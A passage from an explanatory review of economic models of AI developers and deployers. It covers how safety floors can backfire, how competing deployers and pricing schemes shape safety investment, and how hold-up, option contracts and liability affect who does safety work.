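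A floor on the developer alone doesn't lower safety, because the deployer still adds 0.25 to whatever level the developer provides. A floor of 0.40 raises final safety to 0.65. The developer pays for the improvement and the deployer shares the extra revenue, so the developer has reason to prefer a law that targets the deployer.

### Why backfiring is not a quirk of the numbers

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has some floor on the deployer that backfires, as long as each firm receives some of the revenue (Theorem 3.1). This holds for any positive values of the market's price for safety and the two firms' costs.

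The proof starts with the developer's choice without a law, which is already the best outcome available to it. Any outcome in which the deployer goes beyond the floor was also available then, so the developer has no reason to switch to it. The only new outcomes under the law are those in which the deployer would have stopped short of the floor but now has to meet it exactly.

When the floor is just below the unregulated level, the developer can cut its investment and leave the deployer to make up the difference. Final safety and the developer's revenue then fall only slightly. But the developer can cut its investment much further, down to the point where the deployer would rather leave the market, so it saves more than it loses in revenue.

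A weak rule can still lower safety when the deployer's costs are higher. If those costs double in the example, safety without regulation is 0.375. With a floor of 0.37, the developer can no longer cut its investment to zero, because the deployer would leave. The developer instead cuts its investment from 0.25 to about 0.066, and safety falls to 0.37.

### When the firms can renegotiate their shares

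The deployer in the example loses nearly all its profit, so it might demand a larger share of revenue once it learns about the law. In the March 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over this share after the regulator announces the floor and before either firm invests. They assume the firms choose the share that maximises their combined profit.

With a floor of 0.49, the developer's share rises from one half to 351/400, or about 88%, even though the deployer is the firm that needs help. The combined cost is lowest when each firm contributes 0.245, but the developer won't contribute that much unless the deployer would otherwise leave. The deployer's share must therefore be so small that the deployer only just breaks even. The developer earns 0.370, and safety is still 0.49.

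A deployer that earned 0.1875 before the law would probably not accept these terms without a separate payment. However, the paper's simulations still showed backfiring at the same floor under bargaining rules that give weight to each firm's own profit. In the one-attribute game, a wider range of floors backfires when the developer's share is larger, so payment terms affect the size of the problem.

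The 2025 revision treats the revenue share as fixed and uses bargaining as a check on the result. This makes the mechanism easier to see, because the floor alone then changes the developer's behaviour.

### Floors on both firms as a commitment

In the last row of the table, the law requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1. Each firm does 0.5 units of work and earns 0.25, a third more than without a law. These investments also maximize the firms' combined profit.

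They can't reach this outcome by promising to work harder. Suppose the developer keeps its promise and invests 0.5. The deployer earns 0.25 if it also adds 0.5, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25. So it will break its promise, which leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this and invests only 0.25.

Yildirim explains the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither party knows what the other will choose. The incentives in this model are similar, but the deployer knows exactly what the developer has done. The problem arises because the deployer moves last and can't bind itself beforehand. A floor acts as a commitment device by binding the deployer in advance.

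Laufer and colleagues prove that a law of this kind exists for any division of revenue in which both firms get a share (Theorem 3.2). Start from the unregulated investments and require each firm to contribute a small extra amount, ε, so that final safety rises by 2ε. Each firm pays for its own extra work but receives a share of the revenue from both. The developer's profit changes by

δrε − c0ε²,

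which is positive when ε is small. The deployer's gain has the same form, with its own share and cost. In the example, an ε of 0.1 means floors of 0.35 and 0.70, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2275.

Both firms would therefore be willing to pay for such a law, and the authors suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation. Another possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the law to suit themselves. Yildirim reports that opponents of stricter rules accuse their supporters of attempting this. A model with only one developer can't show whether a rule also keeps out that developer's rivals.

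A contract could serve the same purpose as the law if a court could verify each firm's work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that a fixed percentage of revenue is not the best contract for these firms, and that the floors amount to a more detailed contract. The firms need the law because, in the model, they have no other way to make a promise binding.

Regulating both firms can also backfire. Suppose the developer's floor is 0.10 and the deployer's is 0.45. The developer responds to the deployer's floor by cutting its own investment from 0.25 to 0.10, because it then earns 0.215 rather than 0.1875, and final safety falls to 0.45. A developer floor of 0.25 would prevent this cut, even though it requires no more than the developer would invest without any law.

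### Adding performance to the model

In the fuller version of the model, each firm chooses how much to invest in its product's performance and how much in safety, and the market pays for both.

To see how often floors backfire in this setting, Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 games by computer, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 ways of dividing the revenue. Both kinds of work cost the same, and the market valued them equally. The researchers then looked at the revenue shares that firms would choose under three bargaining rules: maximising the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the profit of whichever firm earns less.

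All three games produced some floors that backfired and others that raised both firms' profits. The floors that backfired were just below the unregulated safety level of 0.5 and fell mainly on the deployer. The floors that raised both profits divided the work about equally, and floors of 0.5 and 1 again gave the highest combined profit. These games aren't a sample of real markets, so the share in which a floor backfires would not indicate how common the problem is. They do show that bargaining over revenue does not eliminate it.

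Safety and performance work can also affect each other's costs. Good training data might improve both, while a strict filter might hurt performance by blocking useful answers. When the law applied only to the deployer, the developer in these simulations consistently invested in performance alone and left the deployer to meet the safety requirement.

The revision replaces the theorems for safety alone with two that cover both safety and performance work. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring can occur whenever the two kinds of work don't interfere so strongly that, without a law, a firm would give up one of them. The theorem on mutual benefit also requires that the two kinds of work not help each other too much. If they do, the market may already encourage enough joint investment that pushing both firms a little further doesn't raise their profits.

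The backfiring theorem, as printed in the revision, places the floor just below what the developer would invest without regulation. The intended reference point appears to be the safety of the finished product without regulation. In the worked example, a floor just below the developer's investment of 0.25 changes nothing, and the paper's charts show backfiring just below the product's safety level of 0.5.

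In practice, the condition on interference means that if customers reward performance but pay so little for safety that firms spend nothing on it, safety starts at zero and no floor can lower it. A floor could therefore backfire for faults that customers notice and pay to avoid, such as errors in clinical notes, but the model gives no reason to expect this for harms to outsiders that the market ignores.

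### What happens if the deployer goes first

The formulas of Laufer and colleagues can also show whether backfiring depends on the developer going first. The following test, which is an illustration and not a result from the paper, keeps the equal revenue split and applies the floor of 0.49 to the finished product, but changes who commits first.

The result depends on what happens if the product breaks the law. In one case, the regulator takes it off the market and neither firm earns anything. In the other, the product stays on sale and the deployer pays a heavy fine, while the developer keeps its share of the revenue.

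| Order | No floor | Floor of 0.49, unlawful product earns nothing | Floor of 0.49, only the deployer is fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Simultaneous choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deployer first | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Without a floor, each firm contributes 0.25 in any order. With a floor, they still do if they choose simultaneously. The developer would like the deployer to provide all the safety, but it can't make this happen by investing nothing, because the deployer doesn't see the developer's choice in time to respond. If the deployer planned to supply all 0.49, the developer would gain by adding its usual 0.25. The only equilibrium in which the firms make the product therefore has safety of 0.50.

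If the deployer commits first and an unlawful product earns nothing, the roles reverse. The deployer can commit to no safety work, perhaps by signing a contract that leaves it without reviewers. Although the law names the deployer, the developer must then supply all 0.49 or lose its revenue. It complies and earns 0.0049, while the deployer earns 0.245.

This threat fails if the law penalizes only the deployer for a violation. The developer earns its share whether or not the product is lawful, so it invests only 0.25. The deployer must then add at least 0.24 to reach the floor, and it prefers to add 0.25, as it would without the law.

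Backfiring in this example thus requires a floor and a first mover that can leave the rest of the work to a follower with enough at stake to do it. A developer with hundreds of customers might not care much if a regulator withdrew one deployer's product, in which case that deployer would gain little by going first and doing nothing.

A weak floor can lower safety in the model partly because it applies to the finished product, so one firm's work can replace the other's. Suppose the law instead required the deployer to contribute at least 0.30 through its own work, such as human review of every note. The developer could no longer increase the deployer's contribution by cutting its own, so it would still invest 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.55 whatever order the firms commit in.

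### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The evidence for backfiring in AI is entirely theoretical. Laufer and colleagues derive the effect from assumed costs and revenues and don't test it on firms before and after a law. A developer could gain by cutting its safety work, for the reasons above, but that doesn't establish that any developer has done so.

The model represents safety as a single number, so a unit of the deployer's work can always replace a unit of the developer's. Some safety work may have no such replacement. If only the developer can remove a particular fault from an AI model, and the law requires its removal, a deployer that receives the faulty model can't comply however much it spends. It will abstain, and the developer will lose the sale. A developer that foresees this has a reason to fix the fault first.

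The firms also know everything relevant about each other. This matters because a developer that invests nothing under the floor of 0.49 leaves the deployer barely willing to stay. If the deployer's costs were just over 2% higher than the developer believed, the deployer would leave and the developer would earn nothing. A developer less certain of those costs would probably do some safety work as a margin for error. Safety could still end up at 0.49, because the deployer only has to make up the remaining shortfall from the floor.

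The example also simplifies by assuming perfect enforcement. Suppose instead that the deployer can sell an unlawful product and face an expected fine of only 0.01. If the developer invested nothing, the deployer would rather add 0.25 and risk the fine than pay to reach 0.49. The developer has to invest 0.14 to make compliance worthwhile for the deployer, which is still less than 0.25, and final safety is again 0.49. In this example, weaker enforcement shifts some of the work back to the developer but does not restore the lost safety.

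The theorems cover one developer and one deployer, although the March version illustrates a case with three deployers in different fields, where a common floor of 1.2 on the deployers lowers safety in two of the three fields. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among developers or among deployers as an open question. Competition among developers could weaken the effect considerably. Under the floor of 0.49, a deployer earns 0.0049 with a developer that does no safety work, but 0.1875 with a rival that still invests 0.25 and asks for the same share of revenue. The deployer would have good reason to switch if it could tell the two models apart.

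## One developer serving competing deployers

A developer usually sells the same model to many deployers, some of which compete with one another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell assistants for legal work that they built by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Having competing deployers share a developer changes the incentives for safety. The developer's safety work protects every product at once, so the same spending does more good, and a deployer that makes its product safer can take business from the others.

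Tsoy's model includes both effects. Its four stages work as follows:

1. The developer chooses n, the amount of safety training data it collects, at a cost of λp per unit.
2. The developer bargains over a fee with each deployer separately, and each pair takes the other fees as given. They divide what the deployer gains by using the model instead of doing without AI. The developer's bargaining power is φ (phi), a number between 0 and 1.
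3. Each deployer collects k units of its own safety data, at a cost of λ (lambda) per unit.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Only the deployers lose money when accidents happen, through fines or damage to their reputation. The developer cares about safety because deployers will pay more for a model that saves them trouble.

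### The accident curve

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its baseline safety. Tsoy counts that baseline as one unit of n, which the developer gets for free. The sum k + n^ρ is the product's safety level.

The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's data transfers to the deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's data are as useful as 10 units of the deployer's. If ρ is 0.9, they are as useful as 63. A developer's general examples of careful medical writing might transfer well to a notes assistant for family doctors but poorly to one for eye surgeons.

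The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as the safety level rises. If β is 1, doubling the safety level halves the cost of accidents. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives a rough idea of realistic values. It measures how the error of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, changes with the number of labelled examples. On one task, the fitted exponents for five families of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.64. At 0.64, halving the error takes about three times as much data, and at 0.11 it takes more than 500 times as much. A β of 1 therefore seems optimistic, although a probe's errors are not accidents. The main results don't depend on the exact curve, since Tsoy shows that any smooth curve with diminishing returns leads to similar behaviour.

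### Developer safety replaces deployer safety

Each deployer weighs the profit it loses to accidents against the cost of more data. It minimises

Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk,

where A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one. It therefore has a target safety level, k_m, at which one more unit of data would save exactly what it costs:

k_m = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Each deployer adds only the safety that the developer has not supplied, so k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ). If the developer supplies one more unit of transferable safety, every deployer supplies one unit less, and the product is no safer. Total safety rises only once the deployers have stopped investing in it.

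Suppose, for illustration, that β and λ are both 1 and Ab is 100, so each deployer's target is 10. Let ρ be 0.5, the developer's data cost 0.5 per unit, and the developer's bargaining power be 0.5, with ten deployers paying subscription fees. The developer's data saves each deployer √n in spending, and the developer recovers half of that from each of the ten, or 5√n in total. It keeps investing until the extra fees from one more unit of data, 2.5/√n, equal the cost of that unit, 0.5. That gives n = 25, which contributes 5 toward each deployer's target, and each deployer adds the other 5.

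| | Developer's n | Each deployer adds | Safety level | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer maximises its own profit | 25 | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| Developer maximises combined profit | 100 | 0 | 10 | 49.5 |

The second row keeps the deployers' rule and changes only the developer's aim. The products are equally safe in both rows, but the firms spend 12.5 more in the first, so the developer's underinvestment here wastes money without reducing safety.

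All the firms would gain from moving to the second row if they could agree on who pays. Raising n from 25 to 100 costs the developer 37.5 and saves the deployers 50, but fees rise by only 25. The developer would lose 12.5 and the deployers would gain 25, so the deployers could afford to compensate the developer. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. Each deployer negotiates alone, after the developer has invested, and would benefit from the extra data whether or not it helped pay for it.

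The developer therefore holds back for a different reason than the first mover in the earlier model of substitutes, which held back because the follower's cutback made its own work less effective. Here the developer is paid for the cutback, but it holds back because it receives only half of the saving. Tsoy solves the game only with the developer moving first, so the model doesn't show whether the deployers would do better by committing first.

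### Whether the two kinds of data add up

One-for-one replacement depends on adding k and n^ρ. Tsoy takes this sum from Hanneke and Kpotufe's *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), which studies how much a classifier for one population, the target, gains from data from another, the source. In that paper, unlike in Tsoy's, a larger ρ means worse transfer. When the two datasets are equally noisy, n source examples count as n^(1/ρ) target examples. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) uses the same measure.

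However, their result holds only up to constant factors, and they point out that a learner can do about as well by ignoring the less informative dataset. The sum of two amounts is at most twice the larger one, so the theory doesn't show whether an AI product's safety depends on the sum or only on the larger amount.

The difference matters a great deal for the firms. Suppose only the larger amount counts in the example. If the developer supplies 16 units, worth 4 to each deployer, a deployer that adds nothing loses 25 to accidents, so it prefers to collect 10 units of its own, for a total cost of 20. If the developer supplies 36 units, worth 6, the deployer loses only 16.7 by adding nothing. It therefore stops collecting its own, and the safety level falls from 10 to 6 even though the developer has done more safety work.

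Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, find that when transfer is weak, one dataset or the other determines the best achievable rate of learning. When transfer is strong, the two datasets contain complementary information and together allow much faster learning.

Transfer also varies with the type of risk. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that training models to be truthful lowered their rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and that training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, barely changed either rate. An extension of Tsoy's model accounts for this variation by giving each safety property its own ρ and β.

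The formula also leaves out the damage that a deployer's fine-tuning can do to the developer's safety work. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One medical model family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. A deployer whose fine-tuning makes a model less safe needs to spend part of its safety budget just to restore the model's original level of safety.

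### Why competing deployers spend so much

Competition gives each deployer a reason to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. It profits from those sales, but they add nothing to the industry's total profit.

Tsoy measures how similar the products are with γ (gamma), which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With ten deployers and a γ of 0.5, the formulas imply that when one deployer cuts its unit cost slightly, the other nine together lose three quarters of what that deployer gains. If all the firms in the example agreed to maximise their total profit, the developer would choose an n of about 40, the deployers would add nothing, and the safety level would be 6.3, which rivalry between the deployers raises to 10.

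Counting customers' gains from lower prices and larger sales raises the best level of safety to 9.8, slightly less than the market provides. But Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm of accidents to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower the best level, because more safety makes each use less dangerous but also lowers costs and so increases the number of uses.

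### Why more competition can still lower safety

Competition also shrinks each deployer's business, so each deployer can save less by preventing accidents. The table extends the example to different numbers of deployers, keeping γ at 0.5 and the number of customers the same.

| Deployers | Developer's n | Each deployer adds | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 9.9 | 12.4 |
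| 10 | 25 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 70 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 74 | 0 | 8.6 |

With two deployers, the developer adds nothing to the baseline because it has too few customers to recover the cost from. As the number of deployers grows, each one sells less and lowers its target, and the developer takes over more of the work. Between 10 and 20 deployers, the developer's data exceeds the target and the deployers stop contributing. After that, extra customers increase the developer's return, and safety slowly rises again.

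Making the products more alike (raising γ) has a similar effect. A deployer's target falls at first and starts to rise again only when the products are close substitutes. The turning point is a γ of about 0.67 with two deployers and about 0.90 with ten.

Whether deployers compete on price or quality also matters. Qian and colleagues model one developer and two deployers, but their developer only sets fees and does no safety work. The deployers choose how much data to use for fine-tuning, then set their prices. For given fees, they find that fiercer price competition leads deployers to use less data, because thinner margins make each customer won by quality worth less, while fiercer quality competition leads them to use more. Preparing data can be expensive. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions. The result concerns quality in general, but it should extend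 to safety if buyers can compare products on safety. For example, a company selling a notes assistant to clinics has a reason to prepare more data if clinics can see how often each assistant makes a serious error, and less if they can compare only prices.

Older evidence on software security also shows that competition affects how quickly vendors fix flaws. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied software vendors whose products shared a flaw, as notes assistants built on one model might. Both direct rivals and vendors in other markets with the same flaw influenced how quickly a vendor released a fix. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined web browsers, which are free to users and compete on quality. Vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities when the market was more concentrated, although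 the effect was weaker when one vendor was very dominant. This agrees with the upper rows of the table, where fewer competitors means more safety, but browser makers earn money from advertising, so their incentives differ from those of firms that charge for their product.

### Why subscriptions beat per-token fees

Tsoy compares two ways to pay the developer. A per-token fee rises with the amount of text the model processes. Under a subscription, the deployer pays a fixed sum plus the bare cost of running the model for each use.

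A per-token fee above that cost makes each sale more expensive for the deployer, which then sells less and loses business to its rivals, so it loses more than the developer receives. A fixed sum doesn't make each sale more expensive, so the developer can collect more of the value of its safety work and has a reason to do more of it.

In the example, with γ at 0.5, switching from subscriptions to per-token fees reduces n from 25 to 16.5. The deployers make up the difference, so safety stays at 10, but the total cost rises from 62 to 67.1. With 20 deployers, who add no data of their own, the switch lowers safety from 8.4 to 7.7.

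Usage-based pricing is nonetheless common. Qian and colleagues give the example of OpenAI charging $6 per million tokens to fine-tune its Davinci model and $12 per million to use it.

### Floors on either side

A regulator could require each finished product to meet a minimum safety level, or require the developer to supply a minimum amount of safety data. The table applies Tsoy's results to the example with ten deployers and subscription fees.

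| Rule | Developer's n | Each deployer adds | Safety level | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| Products must reach 8 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 62 |
| Products must reach 12 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 82 |
| Developer must supply 64 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 51.5 |
| Developer must supply 144 | 144 | 0 | 12 | 71.5 |

A floor of 8 on the products has no effect, because the deployers already exceed it. No floor backfires in Tsoy's model, but some do in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost curve and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining.

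A floor of up to 100 on the developer makes safety work cheaper but leaves the products exactly as safe as before. An inspector who checked only the developer would see a large improvement even though patients were no safer. A floor above 100 does raise safety. Its total cost is lower than that of a floor on the products for safety levels below 15, and higher beyond that level. The developer would still much rather have the floor on the products, because reaching a safety level of 12 lowers its profit by about 26 if the law binds the developer and by less than 2 if it binds the deployers. Tsoy warns that a strict floor on the developer could drive it out of the market, and that a strict floor on the products could lead deployers to give up on AI.

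A minimum safety level for the products can also make the developer do more. With 20 deployers and no law, the developer supplies 70 units and the safety level is 8.4. If the law requires a level of 9, the developer raises its supply to 81 units and meets the whole requirement itself, because any gap would cost the deployers money and reduce the fees they are willing to pay.

The same formulas apply to fines and subsidies. In the original example, a fine that doubles the cost of accidents raises the deployers' target from 10 to 14.1. The developer still chooses 25, so the deployers do all the extra work. A subsidy that halves the deployers' data costs raises their target by the same amount. Halving the developer's costs instead would raise n to 100, the level that minimises total cost, but wouldn't make the products safer.

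### Rival developers and open-weight models

Tsoy also sketches what happens when deployers can choose among several developers. If switching is difficult, a deployer can still threaten to leave for a rival, so it pays a lower fee. The threat is worth the same to the deployer however much its current developer has invested, so it doesn't change what the developer gains from one more unit of data, and investment stays the same. If switching were free, competition would eliminate the developers' profits, and they would leave the market until one remained.

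This conclusion holds only if each developer keeps the same number of customers. Suppose two developers each serve five of the ten deployers in the example. Each developer would choose an n of 6.25 by the same formula, because it can recover its costs from only five customers. The deployers would each add 7.5 to reach their target of 10, and the total cost would rise from 62 to 80.25. Competition between developers would duplicate some of the safety work and shift much of it to the deployers.

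Deployers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tsoy assumes that such a model starts with the baseline level of safety and that its users do all further safety work themselves. In the example, a deployer would have to add 9 units to an open-weight model but only 5 to the developer's model, so the developer's safety work saves the deployer 4. The developer receives half of that saving. Across ten deployers, it earns 20 from this work and spends 12 on it, so it still chooses 25.

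However, the thinner margin means the developer can bear less regulation. With an open-weight alternative of otherwise equal quality, the developer would lose money under any floor above 81, even though the total cost of safety is lowest at 100. If deployers then switched to the open-weight model, they would still reach a safety level of 10 but would spend a total of 90. With 20 deployers, safety would also fall, from 8.4 to 7.7.

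### Where the model may not apply

These results all come from a single theoretical preprint, and nobody has tested its predictions on real AI firms. The main version assumes all deployers have the same costs. In an appendix, Tsoy lets the costs differ, which gives each deployer its own target. A developer's investment could then make some products safer while other deployers were still adding data. If one deployer's target were 4 and another's were 10, a contribution worth 5 from the developer would raise the first product's safety and leave the second's unchanged.

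The formulas also hold only if AI makes a small difference to the deployers' costs, so that no firm can use it to drive out its competitors. This condition may hold for a travel agency that adds a chatbot for customer questions, which is Tsoy's example. It is less plausible for a business whose main product is an AI assistant. If better safety could force a rival to close, a deployer might invest far more than the formulas predict, or leave the market.

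The largest omission is catastrophic risk, since a firm can't pay for a catastrophe out of lower profits. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies competition among developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical number of developers, they keep racing even though success would have a negative expected value for them. Tsoy's finding that rivalry encourages safety spending therefore can't be extended to that race.

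## Prices, contracts and liability: when the terms are settled

In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before it knows what deployers will pay, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on how to divide revenue before either invests. The timing and form of payment affect how much safety work each firm does and help explain why a weak safety floor backfires in one model but not the other.

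### Hold-up

Suppose a developer could spend $4 million adapting its model's safety training to one company's notes assistant. This would make the assistant worth $6 million more, but nobody else could use the adaptation. If the two firms negotiate the price afterwards and split the $6 million equally, the developer receives $3 million and loses $1 million. It foresees this and doesn't do the work, so the firms miss a combined net gain of $2 million. Economists call this *hold-up*: a party invests too little because it expects to bargain over the returns after it has spent the money.

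Hold-up often reduces an investment without eliminating it. Suppose, as in the model of Laufer and colleagues, that each unit of safety earns 1 and that x units cost x². A developer that keeps the whole return invests in 0.5 units, while one that keeps half invests in 0.25.

Deployers can suffer hold-up too. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) studies firms that build products on an AI platform whose owner can take much of the return after they have invested. These firms invest more if they can move their products elsewhere, if the owner commits to its fees in advance, or if the owner gives them more bargaining power. But they still invest too little if their work benefits other firms on the platform, even when they keep the whole direct return.

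### When investing in turn helps

De Fraja (1999) argues in *After you sir. Hold-up, direct externalities, and sequential investment* that firms can avoid hold-up by investing one after the other. The later investor must see the earlier choice before making its own. The result holds even when each party's investment directly benefits the other, as safety work on a shared product does.

*Sequential Investments and Options to Own* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1998) describes a 1995 version of De Fraja's argument. In it, one party invests before it has a partner, and many potential partners then compete to work with it. This competition lets the first party collect the full value of its investment, so only the partner's investment still needs protection, which a simple contract can provide. A developer that trains a general-purpose model before signing any deployers is in a similar position if deployers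 compete hard for the model, unlike a developer that tailors its model to one deployer.

Nöldeke and Schmidt propose a different solution, for parties already tied to each other. One party owns the product at first, and the other has an option to buy it later at a price they set in advance. The following example applies this to the developer and deployer, with revenue and costs as above. Combined profit is highest when each contributes 0.5.

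The developer starts with the right to all the revenue, and the deployer can buy that right for 0.75 after both have done their safety work. If the developer has invested 0.5, the deployer can add 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, pay the 0.75 and collect revenue of 1. It breaks even, so it is willing to buy. If the developer has invested less, the deployer would lose money by buying, so it does no safety work and the developer keeps the revenue. The developer earns 0.5 by investing 0.5, and less than 0.25 by investing any smaller amount. Both firms therefore invest the amounts that are best for them jointly, and a payment when they sign the contract can give the deployer a share of the profit.

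If the developer invested too little, both firms would gain by lowering the option price enough that the deployer would buy the product and do its share. Even if they split that gain equally, the developer would earn less than 0.375, so it still prefers to invest 0.5.

The option must stay open until the deployer has finished its own safety work. If it expires earlier, the deployer can let it lapse and then bargain for a lower price. Nöldeke and Schmidt show that an option that expires early can still work, at a different price, if a developer that owned the product alone would invest too much. Such overinvestment can happen when the two parties' investments are substitutes, but when they are complements, no price makes the early-expiring option work.

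Companies do use such options. In 1997, Deutsche Bahn held 50.2% of Arcor, a new telecommunications company that needed a cable network along the railway's lines. Nöldeke and Schmidt report that Deutsche Bahn's partners, led by Mannesmann, had an option to raise their stake to 74.9% in 1999 at a set price. The more Deutsche Bahn invested in the network, the more attractive the option became.

An experiment with human traders and AI agents gives mixed support for options. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a seller can adapt equipment to one buyer's needs. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller made the adaptation.

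| Terms | Pairs of people | Pairs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer offers a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale takes place automatically at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |

The automatic sale gives the seller no financial reason to adapt the equipment, because the price is the same either way. The option gives the seller a financial reason to adapt it, as long as the buyer can't reopen the price. When the parties could renegotiate the option, it still led people to invest more, but the AI agents never invested.

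This differs from Nöldeke and Schmidt's result, probably because their developer can still sell its product on its own if the buyer refuses. The seller in the experiment has equipment that is useless to anyone else, so it may have to accept a low price.

Renegotiation can make a contract worthless in theory as well. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, cites earlier work showing that when investments directly benefit the other party and the parties can't rule out renegotiation, the best contract may be no contract. Evans shows that if negotiations can continue indefinitely, a contract can still lead to an efficient outcome by letting one party set the terms and giving the other an option to trade that never expires. However, this outcome is only one of several equilibria, so each party must expect the other to follow it. If negotiations have a deadline, efficiency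 is still possible when the parties invest one after the other.

### When investing in turn hurts

Smirnov and Wait (2004), in *Hold-up and Sequential Specific Investments*, find that investing in turn can save some projects and prevent others. Their *Timing of investments, holdup and total welfare* explains why the two investors fare differently. Once a project is under way, the parties can write a contract covering the remaining investment. This protects the later investor from hold-up, but not the earlier one, which has already spent its money.

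With the same costs and revenue, if both firms invest at the same time and then split the revenue equally, each invests 0.25 and earns 0.1875. If instead the developer invests first and the firms agree on a fee before the deployer invests, the deployer keeps everything it earns beyond the fee, so it invests 0.5. The developer still invests 0.25, because it receives half of whatever its investment adds to the deal. Safety rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the deployer's profit rises to 0.25 while the developer's stays the same.

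Taking turns can also make a project possible. If the deployer had to pay a further 0.2 to take part, it would refuse to invest at the same time as the developer, because it would earn only 0.1875 before that cost. If the deployer invests second, the firms take the 0.2 into account when they set the fee, and both make a profit.

Waiting can reduce the firms' combined profit, though. Suppose investing one after the other delays the product and loses 10% of its revenue. The deployer still prefers to wait, because it earns 0.203 by investing second. But the developer's profit falls to 0.152, and their combined profit falls from 0.375 to 0.354. A developer with start-up costs of 0.17 would make a profit if both invested at once but not if the deployer waited, so it never starts if it expects the deployer to wait. Smirnov and Wait therefore treat the choice of timing as a further form of hold-up.

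### Why the two AI models disagree about weak floors

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, so it bears none of the extra cost when a floor shifts safety work to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, the developer receives a share of the surplus, which is what the deployer gains from the AI model after paying for accidents and its own safety work. If the developer leaves more work to the deployer, the surplus shrinks and the developer is paid less.

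The next table shows whether this difference is enough to prevent backfiring. It keeps Laufer and colleagues' cost curve and single deployer, with costs and revenue set to 1, and changes only how the developer earns money. The last column shows the effect of a legal minimum for the finished product's safety, set 0.01 below its unregulated level. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from either paper.

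| What the developer receives | Developer invests | Deployer adds | Safety, no floor | Safety, weak floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the revenue | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A fee of half the surplus, set after it invests | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A fixed fee, set before it invests | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The option price of 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the fee is half the surplus, a floor of 0.74 changes nothing. If the developer invested nothing, the deployer would have to meet the floor alone at a cost of 0.548, which would leave a surplus of 0.192 and give the developer 0.096. The developer earns more, 0.1875, by investing 0.25 as before.

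A stricter floor makes this developer invest more. If the law requires a level of 0.90, the developer raises its investment to 0.30 and the deployer adds the remaining 0.60. Under a revenue share, by contrast, a floor of 0.60 leads the developer to cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.05.

The form of payment matters more here than when the firms agree on it. If, before investing, they agreed to split the revenue that remains after the deployer's safety costs, the developer would still invest 0.25, and a floor of 0.74 would still have no effect. But under that contract, the deployer can exaggerate its costs. If the firms instead negotiate a fee after the developer invests, they don't need an audit, but both must be able to estimate the cost of the remaining safety work.

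The table suggests that the cost curve and the competition in Tsoy's model are not needed to prevent backfiring. Bargaining is not enough to prevent it if the firms bargain only over shares of revenue, as they do in one version of Laufer and colleagues' model. *Fine-Tuning Games* uses the same kind of contract, and most of the bargaining rules it considers give both firms part of the revenue, even when one has much higher costs.

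A real developer's incentives therefore depend on how its prices respond to its customers' costs. A large deployer that negotiates its price can ask for a discount because the AI model needs extensive review. A small deployer that pays a published price per token may be unable to do this. Its extra costs then affect the developer only if it uses the AI model less or stops using it. For small deployers like this, the revenue-share model may be the better guide, and the risk of backfiring is greater.

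### Moving liability from one firm to the other

An appendix to Tsoy's paper covers the case where the developer, as well as the deployers, is liable for accidents. It finds that simply splitting the existing liability between the firms changes neither their investments nor their profits. For example, if the law moves $2 million of expected losses from a deployer to the developer, the developer raises its fee by $2 million.

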